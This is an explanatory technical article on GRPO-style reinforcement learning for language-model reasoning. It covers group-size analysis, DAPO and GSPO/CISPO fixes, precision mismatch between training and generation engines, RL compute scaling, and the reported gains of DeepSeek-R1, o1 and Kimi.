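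### Groups without a learning signal

A group teaches the policy nothing about correctness if all its attempts are right or all are wrong. The attempts are independent draws, so the probability of at least one of each is

1 − p^G − (1−p)^G

If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, the chance that every attempt in a group of 16 fails is 0.99^16, or about 85%. The chance that all succeed is negligible, so about 15% of groups contain both right and wrong answers.

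| True success rate | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 1.6% | 6.2% |
| 1% or 99% | 7.7% | 14.9% | 47.4% |
| 10% or 90% | 57.0% | 81.5% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 99.2% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

GRPO filters its own training data in this way. Problems that are far too hard for the policy drop out, as do those it already solves reliably, and the selection changes as the policy improves. In pooled rejection sampling, by contrast, problems that the model always solves supply the most training examples.

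The filter acts only after sampling, so it doesn't save the compute spent on attempts. If all 32 problems in one of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training steps had a success rate of 1%, about five groups would contain both right and wrong answers. The other 27 groups, with 432 attempts, would contribute nothing through the accuracy reward, although differences in format could still produce an update.

*SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) describes a training run in which 85% of groups had no gradient at the worst point. It also defines a threshold success rate below which most groups are uniform. From the formula above, this threshold is about 8% for groups of eight and 4% for groups of 16.

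*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) compared training checkpoints and found that models performed worse when more problems had no correct attempt, with a correlation of −0.86. This doesn't show that the lack of correct attempts caused the worse performance, since weaker models also fail more problems.

Lucky guesses pass GRPO's filter, as they do in rejection sampling. If a policy guesses blindly on a question with four options, 99% of its groups of 16 answers will contain both right and wrong ones.

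### How large should a group be?

Zhou and colleagues analyse GRPO as a U-statistic, which is an average of some function over all the pairs (or larger subsets) in a sample. They start with a simplified version that leaves out clipping, the KL penalty and the division by the standard deviation, and extend parts of the analysis to the full algorithm in a supplement. If g_i is the gradient of attempt i's log-probability, the simplified update is the average over all pairs of

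½ (g_i − g_j)(r_i − r_j)

If a correct attempt earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, a pair of attempts with equal rewards contributes nothing to the update. A mixed pair moves the policy towards the correct attempt and away from the wrong one. Eight attempts form 28 pairs, of which 16 are mixed if four attempts are correct, 12 if two are, 7 if one is, and none if the attempts are all correct or all wrong.

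The pairs also resolve a problem with the baseline. A baseline should not depend on the attempt being scored, but a group's mean includes that attempt's own reward. Zhou and colleagues instead use the mean reward of the other G − 1 attempts. Switching to the full mean only multiplies the update by (G−1)/G, or 7/8 for a group of eight, which a slightly higher learning rate offsets.

Zhou and colleagues assess this baseline by comparing GRPO with an oracle, a hypothetical algorithm that knows the policy's exact success rate on every problem. For one problem, the expected squared error of GRPO's gradient is the oracle's error, which shrinks in proportion to 1/G, plus a remainder that shrinks in proportion to 1/G². With large groups, the remainder hardly matters, so GRPO does about as well as it would with a perfect value model for whole problems.

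They checked this on 500 arithmetic questions with three versions of a policy based on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model. GRPO's error was already close to the oracle's at a group size of 8 and almost indistinguishable from it at 32 or 64. REINFORCE without a baseline had the largest error in every case.

The proof that no other per-problem baseline does better in large groups assumes that the size of an attempt's gradient is uncorrelated with its reward. The toy policy that was right 80% of the time violates this assumption, which is why its average reward was a poor baseline. The oracle also uses just one number per problem, so the result doesn't cover a value model that could judge individual steps.

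Larger groups are not free. If a trainer can afford N attempts per update, bigger groups mean fewer problems, B = N/G. The error over a batch of problems depends on

c₁/B + c₂/(BG) + c₃/(BG²)

where c₁ measures how much the true gradient differs between problems, c₂ is the oracle's error and c₃ reflects the size of the gradients. Substituting N/G for B gives (c₁G + c₂ + c₃/G) / N, which is smallest at

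G = √(c₃/c₁)

This formula includes neither N nor the number of training steps, so the best group size should stay the same as the compute budget grows, though it can differ between models and problem sets.

Larger groups make a given hard problem more likely to yield a signal, but they don't produce more correct solutions per attempt. If the policy solves each problem 1% of the time, 1,024 attempts will produce about 10 correct ones on average, whatever the group size. Groups of 16 cover 64 problems, of which about 9.5 will have at least one correct attempt on average. Groups of 64 cover 16 problems, of which about 7.6 will.

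The training experiments only weakly support the predicted group size. On GSM8K, Zhou and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model five times at each of six group sizes from 4 to 128. A group size of 32 was best at every checkpoint except the first, but most of the differences were not statistically significant. On MATH, with a 7-billion-parameter model, the best size was 64 for budgets of 1,024 and 2,048 attempts and 128 for 4,096. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the best size changed because the number of training problems was limited, which their theory ignores. But each MATH result comes from a single run, and accuracy varied irregularly with group size, so the change could also be due to chance. The results give little reason to tune the group size finely.

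In *SPPO*, Wang and colleagues estimate how hard a problem is without using a group. They make one attempt per problem and train a value model to predict the chance of success from the problem alone. The advantage is the reward minus that prediction, and every token gets the same advantage, as in GRPO. On the 7-billion-parameter policy, SPPO matched the accuracy of GRPO with groups of eight and trained 5.9 times faster. A value model of 1.5 billion parameters worked as well as one of 7 billion, which suggests that predicting whether a policy will solve a problem is much easier than judging its unfinished reasoning.

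## What had to change for the method to work at scale?

The published description of GRPO was not enough to reproduce DeepSeek's results. A team from ByteDance and Tsinghua University applied it to Qwen2.5-32B, an open model, and reached 30% on AIME 2024 (*DAPO*, 2025), whereas DeepSeek had reached 47% from the same model. Researchers have since found problems in several details of the objective and, increasingly, in the hardware and software used for training.

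### Dividing by length and by the standard deviation

GRPO averages over the tokens of each attempt before it averages over attempts. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, pointed out that this makes each token count for less in a longer attempt. Suppose two wrong attempts have an advantage of −0.58, but one is 500 tokens long and the other 5,000. Each token of the short attempt gets a penalty of 0.00116, and each token of the long one gets a tenth of that. Training therefore favours longer attempts when the answer is wrong and shorter ones when it is correct.

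DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses grew longer during training, and many researchers took this as a sign that it was learning to reason. Liu and colleagues argue that the length bias may explain part of the growth. Their variant, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), divides by a constant instead of the attempt's length and does not divide by the standard deviation. When they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on MATH problems with each method, responses under GRPO kept getting longer even as the reward levelled off. Dr. GRPO largely prevented this and made wrong answers on five test sets much shorter, with similar accuracy.

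All five open-source PPO implementations that the researchers checked also divide by length, although PPO's formula doesn't include this step. The researchers suspect that programmers carried it over from pre-training code, where it is harmless because all texts have the same length.

Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to very easy and very hard problems, but this seems to matter little in practice. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) got similar results whether they divided by the group's standard deviation, the whole batch's, or neither.

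### Entropy collapse, wasted groups and truncated answers

Entropy measures how widely a policy spreads its probability over possible next tokens. In the DAPO team's first runs, entropy fell quickly and the attempts in some groups became nearly identical, so GRPO had little to compare.

The team blamed the upper clipping limit. With ε = 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before its gradient vanishes. A token at 0.9 has a nominal limit of 1.08, which doesn't constrain it because a probability can't exceed 1. Clipping therefore mainly limits increases in the rare tokens that might begin a different solution. The team raised the upper ε to 0.28 but left the lower one at 0.2, because loosening the lower limit could push unlikely tokens to a probability of zero. Under the new setting, the rare token can rise only to 0.0128 in one batch, but ten batches in a row at the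 limit would take it to about 0.12, compared with 0.06 under the old setting.

Dynamic sampling discards groups whose attempts are all right or all wrong and keeps sampling until the batch is full of mixed groups. This takes more attempts per update, but training reached the same accuracy sooner because it needed fewer updates. Generation time also depended mostly on the longest attempts, so the extra ones added little time.

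Another problem was that trainers usually penalise attempts that hit the length limit, even if the reasoning was sound but unfinished. The team first left these attempts out of the update. They then added a penalty that rises steadily from 0 at 16,384 tokens to 1 at the limit of 20,480, so an attempt of 18,432 tokens loses half a point.

They also averaged over all the tokens in a group together, which removes the length bias within the group. They dropped the KL penalty because a model that learns to reason at length has to move far from its starting point. Liu and colleagues dropped it too, arguing that a rule that checks answers stays reliable when the policy moves away from the text a reward model would have been trained on, while a learned reward model does not.

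| Version | AIME 2024 accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 30% |
| + leaving out truncated attempts | 36% |
| + higher upper clipping limit | 38% |
| + gradual length penalty | 41% |
| + averaging over all tokens | 42% |
| + dynamic sampling | 50% |

The team added the changes in this order, so the table doesn't show what each would achieve alone. The two 2024 AIME papers have 30 questions in total, so a gain of one or two points is less than one question. The team valued token averaging mainly because it made training more stable.

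### Unstable probability ratios

Many large models are mixtures of experts. Each layer has many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. This saves computation, but a small change in the parameters can change which experts process a token and sharply change its probability. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a single update to a 48-layer model changed about 10% of the experts selected for the same response. *Predictive Routing Replay for MoE-based LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Dong, Chen and colleagues) calls this router drift.

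GRPO's probability ratio ρ then fluctuates for reasons that have little to do with learning. Zheng and colleagues, who work at Alibaba, could train such a model properly with GRPO only by recording the old policy's choice of experts and reusing it when they computed the ratios. This costs memory and communication between GPUs. Their alternative, GSPO, computes one ratio for the whole response:

s = ( π(y | x) / π_old(y | x) )^(1/|y|)

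The ratio s is the geometric mean of the token ratios. If one token's ratio in a 10,000-token response jumps to 2 while the others stay at 1, s is 1.00007. The clipping range is therefore narrow, from 0.9997 to 1.0004, and clipping removes entire responses. GSPO discarded a share of tokens about a hundred times larger than GRPO did, yet reached higher accuracy with the same compute.

Zheng and colleagues attribute the improvement to the whole-response ratio, because the reward also applies to the whole response. But the clipping may account for most of it. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) removed the ratio as a weight on the gradient but kept the clipping of whole responses, and the learning curves with and without the weight mostly overlapped. The benefit of clipping whole responses instead of tokens also varies between tests. In *Group Adaptive Clipping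 Policy Optimization* (2026), it raised AIME 2024 accuracy from 14.6% to 17.9%, but raised the average across mathematics tests only from 37.6% to 37.9%.

The Chinese company MiniMax kept the token ratios and changed what clipping does to them. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) reports that ordinary clipping removed some tokens after the first update on each batch, so they contributed nothing to later updates. The company's method, CISPO, caps the token's weight but keeps its gradient:

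min(ρ, ε_max) · A · ∇log π

If A is positive and ρ is 1.5, PPO with ε = 0.2 gives the token no gradient, while CISPO gives it a weight of 1.5, or ε_max if that is lower. MiniMax still used CISPO in *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026).

### Two engines that disagree

*From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) describes reinforcement learning for the most advanced models as mostly a problem of engineering, stability and throughput. Trainers use one program to generate attempts quickly and another to compute gradients. Both run the same model, but they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token.

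Rounding is one reason the generation and training engines can get different results from the same numbers. In a 4-bit number format, (0.5 + 0.5) + 2 gives 3, but 0.5 + (0.5 + 2) gives 2, because 2.5 rounds down to 2. The generation engine works token by token while the training engine processes a whole response at once, so they may add the numbers in a different order. Trainers often widen the gap by generating at lower precision to save time.

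Some programming tasks take an agent minutes and others take hours or days, so GPUs would sit idle if they all waited for the slowest attempt. Asynchronous training avoids this by continuing to generate attempts while the model is being updated, which means some attempts come from an older version of the model. PipelineRL loads new parameters in the middle of a response, so the tokens in one response can come from several versions. Khatri and colleagues found that PipelineRL reached about the same final performance as generating attempts in large batches, but with much less compute. It worked best when the trainer could get at most eight updates ahead of the generators.

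Engineers can reduce the rounding differences. Marek and Ryabinin (2026), in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, describe GPU programs that always add numbers in the same order but use the hardware less efficiently. Khatri and colleagues computed the model's final layer at 32-bit precision in both engines, which raised the estimated ceiling on its pass rate from 0.52 to 0.61. For mixtures of experts, *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* proposes recording the experts chosen during generation and reusing them in training. When *ReSPO* (2026) tested this on a 30-billion-parameter model, the training score late in the run rose by 1.84 points and its fluctuations shrank from 2.11 points to 0.75.

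Trainers can correct for the remaining mismatch with importance sampling, which multiplies each token's gradient by π_train/π_gen, the ratio of the two engines' probabilities for that token. If the generation engine gave a token a probability of 0.001 and the training engine gives it 0.02, the ratio is 20, and one rare token can dominate the update. Truncated importance sampling caps the ratio, for instance at 2, which makes the updates less noisy but the correction inexact.

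### Drift and score centering

Tiny mismatches between the policy and the distribution its training tokens come from can ruin reinforcement learning, even though supervised fine-tuning works well on text from an entirely different model. Marek and Ryabinin explain this with a case where every attempt earns a reward of 1, so there is nothing to learn. If the tokens come from the policy itself, the updates cancel on average, but tokens from a slightly different distribution leave a net update that pulls the model towards that distribution.

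Suppose rounding makes the generation engine give a token a probability of 0.51 when the training engine gives it 0.50. Training pulls the model towards 0.51. Once the generation engine receives the new parameters, it may give the token 0.52, which becomes the new target. Marek and Ryabinin call this bias drift. In ordinary fine-tuning the target stays fixed, so the error doesn't build up.

GRPO's baseline reduces drift but doesn't remove it. The advantages in a group add up to zero, but at a given point in a response the expected advantage is positive after a good step and negative after a mistake. Score centering instead subtracts the unwanted average at every token:

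∇log π_train(token) − Σ_v π_gen(v) ∇log π_train(v)

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and storing every probability for 1,024 attempts of 32,000 tokens would take about 20 terabytes. Marek and Ryabinin instead store the probabilities of the 128 most probable tokens at each position and estimate the rest from the training engine. This changed the running time by less than 1%.

One experiment tested the method on a 30-billion-parameter model while lowering the precision of the generation engine. At 8 bits, training was stable without any correction and reached 58% accuracy on the training problems. When the model's record of earlier tokens was also stored at 4 bits, uncorrected training collapsed within 200 steps, while score centering reached 52% and truncated importance sampling 51%. With a cruder number format, score centering reached 30%, truncated importance sampling 12% and every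 other method less than 5%. Combining score centering with importance sampling worked best in a separate test on a smaller model, with generation weights up to 64 updates old.

These conditions were deliberately severe and the responses short because milder mismatches showed no clear difference within the available compute. Marek and Ryabinin expect mild drift to cause the same damage over longer runs but did not test this directly. *Regularized Score Centering* (2026) adds a KL penalty that keeps the trained model close to the one generating the attempts.

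### Can small runs predict large ones?

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours comparing training methods (a GPU-hour is one processor running for one hour). They described each run with a curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the pass rate on 1,000 held-out problems from the training collection, C is the compute spent, R₀ is the starting pass rate and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. If B is 2, the model makes 80% of its total gain by twice C_mid and 94% by four times.

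The ScaleRL recipe combines CISPO, PipelineRL and the 32-bit final layer. It also leaves out groups with identical rewards and permanently drops problems that the model solves at least 90% of the time. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run on an 8-billion-parameter model closely predicted performance at 100,000 GPU-hours.

When Khatri and colleagues changed only the loss in an earlier version of the recipe, GSPO and CISPO had a much higher ceiling than DAPO's loss. But when they put DAPO's loss back into the finished recipe, the ceiling was about the same and training was less efficient. Removing the 32-bit layer also made little difference for the 8-billion-parameter model, though the layer still helped a larger mixture-of-experts model. These changes seem to overlap, so their separate gains can't be added together.

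Longer responses and a larger model did raise the performance ceiling. Raising the response limit from 14,000 to 32,000 tokens slowed early progress but gave better final results. The larger mixture-of-experts model surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of its reinforcement learning compute. Changing the group size between 8 and 32, with the total number of attempts fixed, made almost no difference.

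*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested the curve against a simpler formula in which performance rises in proportion to the logarithm of compute. Both fitted the observed data very well, because most runs end long before performance levels off. Estimates of A from such runs are therefore uncertain. Predictions were reliable up to about twice the compute in mathematics, but less so in coding and planning. The main test of ScaleRL also only doubled the compute.

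### From 5% of pre-training to several times as much

The compute used for reinforcement learning has grown enormously since DeepSeek-R1. Lambert compares it with the compute used to pre-train the same model:

| Model | Pre-training, million GPU-hours | Reinforcement learning, million GPU-hours | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 2.66 | 0.14 | about 5% |
| Reflection AI's Beam (October 2026) | under 4.1 | about 7.1 | over 1.7 times |
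| Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small (November 2026) | about 0.11 | about 0.44 | about 4 times |

The pre-training figure for Inkling 2 Small is partly a guess, because the company didn't publish the number of GPUs. GPU-hours also overstate reinforcement learning's share of the computation, since GPUs do fewer calculations per hour when they generate text. The trend is still clear. Lambert also cites the research firm SemiAnalysis, which estimates that post-training, including reinforcement learning, grew from 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 to 55% in late 2026. Over the same period, it estimates, pre-training fell from 67% to 7%.

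Spending more on reinforcement learning than on pre-training doesn't guarantee a leading model. According to FutureSearch, Beam ranked 11th of the 12 open-weight models on the Artificial Analysis index.

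## How large are the reported gains on mathematics and expert questions?

Reported gains range from about 5 percentage points to more than 60, and the starting models also differ widely. Some had already been trained to imitate worked solutions to mathematics problems, while others had only been pre-trained.

### Five points for a small mathematics model

In the experiment that introduced GRPO, Shao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 144,000 questions related to GSM8K and MATH. Accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, which no open model had solved more than half of before. The earlier stages of the model's training had added much more:

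| Stage | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Programming model, before mathematical pre-training | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| After mathematical pre-training | 64.2% | 36.2% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 82.9% | 46.8% |
| After GRPO | 88.2% | 51.7% |

Reinforcement learning supplied 4.9 of the 39.2 points gained on MATH, about an eighth. This share slightly understates its contribution, because the unsolved problems get harder as accuracy rises. On GSM8K, the reinforcement learning method GRPO removed nearly a third of the remaining errors.

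The training questions were all in English, but scores on two Chinese tests also rose, from 73.2% to 79.6% and from 84.6% to 88.8%, so the model had learned more than how to answer one set of questions. Taking a majority vote among 64 attempts raised the trained model's score on MATH to 60.9%, a bigger improvement than GRPO had brought.

Shao and colleagues limited attempts to 1,024 tokens. That leaves little room to notice a mistake and start again.

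### From 15.6% to 77.9% without worked solutions

DeepSeek-R1-Zero had a limit 32 times as high and a far larger starting model. DeepSeek applied GRPO to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, without supervised fine-tuning first. The prompt specified the format but gave no advice on how to reason.

Over 10,400 training steps, the model made about 5.3 million attempts. Its average accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or from about 5 of the 30 questions to 23. Majority voting raised it to 86.7%, or 26 questions. These figures come from the revised version of *DeepSeek-R1* and differ from those in the first preprint. The run took 198 hours on 512 GPUs and cost an estimated $202,000, not counting pre-training.

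The starting score of 15.6% makes the gain look larger than it would to a user. A base model only continues text, and part of what it learns in reinforcement learning is to finish with an answer in the right format. DeepSeek-V3, an assistant DeepSeek made from the same base model by conventional fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, scored 39.2%. R1-Zero got about twice as many questions right as DeepSeek-V3.

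Most of the improvement was on hard problems. R1-Zero quickly reached 90–95% on the three easiest levels of MATH and stayed there, while its accuracy on the hardest level climbed from about 55% to 90% over the whole training run.

As the responses grew longer, words that signal self-criticism, such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify", became five to seven times as frequent. "Wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became common after step 8,000. *DeepSeek-R1* presents this as a strategy that emerged from the reward alone. However, the developers doubled the length limit to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200, and accuracy and response length both jumped at that point. Some of the late improvement probably came from the higher limit.

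R1-Zero's pre-training data also already contained a lot of mathematics and code, and some of the web pages included answers written by OpenAI's models. To test the method on a model that could not have been trained on o1's reasoning, the developers used Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out a month before o1. After about 10,000 updates, it scored 22.3% on AIME 2024 and 18.1% on AIME 2025, while the standard instruction-tuned version scored 7.9% and 4.6%. The gain was much smaller than R1-Zero's.

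In DeepSeek's early experiments, two small models, a 7-billion-parameter model and a 16-billion-parameter mixture of experts, made no meaningful progress on AIME. They tended to repeat themselves as their responses grew longer. Qwen2-Math-7B may have done better because of its specialised mathematical pre-training.

### The four stages of DeepSeek-R1

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek therefore built a second model, DeepSeek-R1, in four stages:

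1. For the "cold start", annotators rewrote some of R1-Zero's correct solutions in a conversational style, and DeepSeek-V3 rewrote more of them in the same way. The developers fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3-Base on several thousand of these examples.
2. They trained the result with GRPO and rule-based rewards, adding a reward for keeping to one language.
3. They used rejection sampling to collect about 600,000 correct solutions from the new model. To these they added about 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other tasks, then fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3-Base again on the whole set.
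4. They ran another 1,700 steps of reinforcement learning. In the last 400, they also used learned reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. They kept this part short so that the policy would not learn to exploit those models.

The table shows the models' scores after each stage. SimpleQA consists of short questions about obscure facts. ArenaHard uses a language model to judge responses to open-ended requests.

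| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | SimpleQA | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-Base | 15.6% | – | 20.1% | – |
| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 75.8% | 30.3% | 53.6 |
| R1 after the cold start | 59.0% | 66.1% | 17.8% | 77.0 |
| R1 after reasoning reinforcement learning | 74.0% | 70.7% | 28.2% | 73.2 |
| R1 after rejection sampling | 78.1% | 71.2% | 24.9% | 75.6 |
| Finished R1 | 79.8% | 71.5% | 30.1% | 92.3 |

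The cold-start model was trained from a fresh copy of the base model, not from R1-Zero, so the fact that its score was lower than R1-Zero's does not show that fine-tuning did damage. Training on several thousand edited R1-Zero solutions raised the base model's AIME score from 15.6% to 59.0%, which is about 70% of the gain that R1-Zero needed millions of attempts to make.

The first round of reinforcement learning then added 15 points on AIME and 4.6 on GPQA Diamond. The last two stages together added 5.8 points on AIME and less than 1 on GPQA Diamond. The final stage mainly improved responses to ordinary requests, as measured by ArenaHard, although R1's rating on the programming site Codeforces also rose from 1,746 to 2,029.

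The finished R1 scored 4.3 points lower than R1-Zero on GPQA Diamond, a gap of eight or nine questions that the developers report as statistically significant. R1 also did worse on a Chinese mathematics olympiad, scoring 78.8% to R1-Zero's 88.1%. Making the reasoning readable may have reduced accuracy. But R1's training also used less compute, about 41,000 GPU-hours compared with 101,000 for R1-Zero, and its first round of reinforcement learning kept the lower length limit throughout. The published results don't separate these explanations.

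On AIME 2025, which appeared after R1's training, the model solved 75% of the questions. The average human contestant solved 41%.

### OpenAI's o1 and Kimi k1.5

OpenAI had announced similar results four months before DeepSeek. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1 solved 74.4% of AIME 2024 questions on a single attempt, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o, the company's general-purpose model at the time. A vote among 64 attempts raised o1's score to 83.3%, and choosing among 1,000 attempts with a learned scoring function raised it to 93%. OpenAI also found that accuracy improved smoothly with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent reasoning about each problem.

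The announcement does not describe the algorithm, the rewards or the model that o1 started from. The 65-point difference from GPT-4o therefore compares two products rather than one model before and after training.

*Kimi k1.5* (Du, Gao and colleagues, 2025), from a third team at the Chinese company Moonshot, appeared in the same month as DeepSeek's results and reported 77.5% on AIME and 96.2% on 500 problems from MATH. The team fine-tuned its model on long reasoning, then applied reinforcement learning with an algorithm other than GRPO and without a value model, process rewards or tree search. The two teams reached nearly the same AIME score with different algorithms, which suggests that the result doesn't depend on the details of GRPO. Du and colleagues also transferred much of the ability to a version that writes shorter responses, which scored 60.8% on AIME.

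### Do the models reason better or know more?

Reinforcement learning with outcome rewards raised scores on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall. The base model scored 20.1%, and R1-Zero scored about 30% after reinforcement learning. During R1's training, the first round of reinforcement learning raised the score from 17.8% to 28.2%. The finished R1 also scored about 30%, so comparing only R1-Zero with R1 would miss these gains.

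Training more likely improved the models' use of what they had stored in pre-training than taught them new facts. Practice on mathematics, programming, science and logic problems can hardly have taught them so many obscure facts, especially with one bit of feedback per attempt. A model that first writes down what it associates with a person or place may recall the fact it needs, or find a reason to reject a wrong answer. The trained models may also guess more often, which increases the number of correct answers, or state their answers more clearly than a base model does. The scores alone are not enough to tell which of these happened.

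Comparisons between models show more clearly that one model can reason better than another but know less. In DeepSeek's tests, o1-mini, a smaller version of o1, scored 63.6% on AIME 2024 and only 7.0% on SimpleQA, while GPT-4o scored 9.3% on AIME and 38.2% on SimpleQA.

GPQA Diamond falls between these two tests, since its questions may require both specialist facts and several steps of reasoning. DeepSeek also fine-tuned small models on R1's solutions, and these fell further behind on GPQA Diamond than on AIME. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 28.9% on AIME, three times GPT-4o's score, but only 33.8% on GPQA Diamond, where GPT-4o scored 49.9% and guessing would score 25%. A version with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on AIME and 62.1% on GPQA Diamond. A small model can apparently learn to solve competition problems, but it has less capacity to store facts about chemistry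 and biology.

OpenAI's results by subject fit this explanation:

| GPQA Diamond subject | GPT-4o | o1 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 59.5% | 92.8% | 33.3 points |
| Chemistry | 40.2% | 64.7% | 24.5 points |
| Biology | 61.6% | 69.2% | 7.6 points |
| All questions | 50.6% | 77.3% | 26.7 points |

Physics problems often require a long derivation from a few known laws, while biology depends more on remembering particular findings. The biology result is weak evidence, however. The overall scores imply that only about 19 of the 198 questions are on biology, so 7.6 points is equivalent to one or two questions.

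R1's training data may also have helped with GPQA Diamond in particular. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning set included 22,000 multiple-choice science questions, nearly half on chemistry and almost a third on biology. R1 was therefore trained on both the benchmark's subjects and its format. Du and colleagues left multiple-choice questions out of their training set because a model can too easily guess the answer.

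How these scores compare with those of human experts depends on which experts took the test. OpenAI found that o1 was more accurate than the experts with PhDs it recruited, but cautioned that this did not make o1 more capable than a PhD in every respect. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that PhD-level experts who could search the web did better than R1, which had no web access.

### Where the scores stand in late 2026

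Models now score close to the maximum on the tests used to demonstrate these gains. In 2024, OpenAI already considered GSM8K and MATH too easy to separate the leading models. At its best, o1 solved all but about two of the 30 questions on AIME 2024. The top models score 95% on Vals AI's GPQA Diamond leaderboard, compared with 71.5% for R1. Even on FrontierMath, the highest score had reached 94% by September, according to Benjamin Todd's October 2026 review of AI forecasts, *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

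Outcome rewards are not the only cause of these later scores, because developers changed several other things at the same time, including the training that comes before reinforcement learning. Lambert describes a middle stage in which developers train models on high-quality text and written-out reasoning, and he considers it crucial to making large-scale reinforcement learning work. He is unsure whether any base models with little ability to reason step by step still exist, even inside the companies that build them. A new model may therefore start reinforcement learning with abilities that R1-Zero had to acquire during it.

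Many models also learn from the outputs of stronger ones, a method called distillation. DeepSeek compared this method with reinforcement learning on the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B. After more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, the model scored 47.0% on AIME 2024 and 55.0% on GPQA Diamond. Fine-tuning the base model instead on R1's 800,000 examples, without reinforcement learning, gave 72.6% and 62.1%. Outcome rewards contributed to the distilled model's scores only through R1's training, so those scores are weak evidence of what outcome rewards would do for a 32-billion-parameter model directly.

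The amount of computation used for each answer has also changed. On 366 competition problems from 2024, R1 solved 61.8% and wrote an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem, while GPT-4o solved 24.7% with 711 tokens. A vote among 16 GPT-4o attempts used more text than one R1 attempt but barely raised GPT-4o's score. Extra computation helps most when a model has learned to check its work and try another approach, so we can't simply divide the improvement into a share for training and a share for longer answers.

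Differences in access to tools further complicate the comparison. R1 had to do every calculation in text, without a calculator or a search engine. Lambert reports that developers now train models as agents in about a million environments, where they learn to act over many steps. A model that can run a program may solve a problem by testing thousands of cases, which R1 could not have done with written arithmetic.

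Recent training methods combine several of these changes. Lambert describes one used for DeepSeek V4 and the latest GPT models, among others. Developers first train a separate specialist model for each domain, partly by reinforcement learning. A single student model then writes its own attempts and learns from the specialists' predictions for each token. The student's skill in mathematics may originate in rewards for correct answers, but the student learns it from a much more detailed signal than one number per attempt.

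## How much of the gain comes from the algorithm, the data and the reward?

A model's score after training depends on the algorithm, the choice of problems and the reward. It also depends on how much practice the model has had at putting its answer in the place the verifier checks. A higher score alone doesn't show which of these caused the gain, so researchers change one of them and keep the rest the same.

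### Does GRPO beat imitation of correct attempts?

*DeepSeekMath*, which introduced GRPO, compared it with offline and online rejection sampling fine-tuning (RFT). Offline RFT drew all its attempts from the starting model, while online RFT drew from the current policy. The two did about equally well early in training, when the current policy still resembled the starting model, but online RFT did better later. GRPO did better than both. However, it differed from them both in learning from failed attempts and in using graded scores from a learned reward model, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

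In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) gave every method the same right-or-wrong verifier. RAFT, their version of online RFT, samples four attempts at each of 1,024 problems using the current policy, trains on the correct attempts and repeats. RAFT++ adds PPO's probability ratio and clipping. The table shows average accuracy on three mathematics tests.

| Method | Learns from failures | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
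|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | no | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | no | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| REINFORCE | yes | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| PPO | yes | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| GRPO | yes | 56.3% | 28.4% |

Every method raised Qwen's score by more than 28 points, and the best and worst were only 4 points apart. RAFT++ came within a point of GRPO on both models without using failed attempts. It learned faster than GRPO for about the first 100 iterations, then slowed as its entropy fell and its attempts became more alike.

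Xiong and colleagues conclude that GRPO does better than REINFORCE mainly because it ignores problems on which every attempt fails. Their version of REINFORCE gave correct attempts a reward of +1 and wrong ones −1, with no baseline. When all four attempts at a problem failed, it made all four less probable, while GRPO gave each an advantage of zero. Dropping such problems improved REINFORCE more than any other single change. Dropping problems with only correct attempts helped little, as did dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards.

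One of their own results fits this conclusion poorly. REINFORCE did not improve when they subtracted the group's mean reward, even though this also gives those problems an advantage of zero. They ran these tests only on the Llama model.

### The same problems and the same verifier

In *Is it RL or Data?*, Lakshya Chaudhry compared RFT and GRPO on a task with an unlimited supply of new problems. Each problem gives a range of whole numbers and a series of operations. For example, the model might have to take the multiples of 8 from 3 to 51, square them, reverse the digits of each square and find the median, using the lower of the two middle values. The answer is 652.

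Both methods trained only a small set of parameters added to Qwen3-4B-Base. Chaudhry used three sets of training problems. The easy set had 100 problems that the model usually solved, and the mixed set had 100 of varying difficulty. The curated set contained the 73 problems from the mixed set that the model had solved one to seven times in eight attempts.

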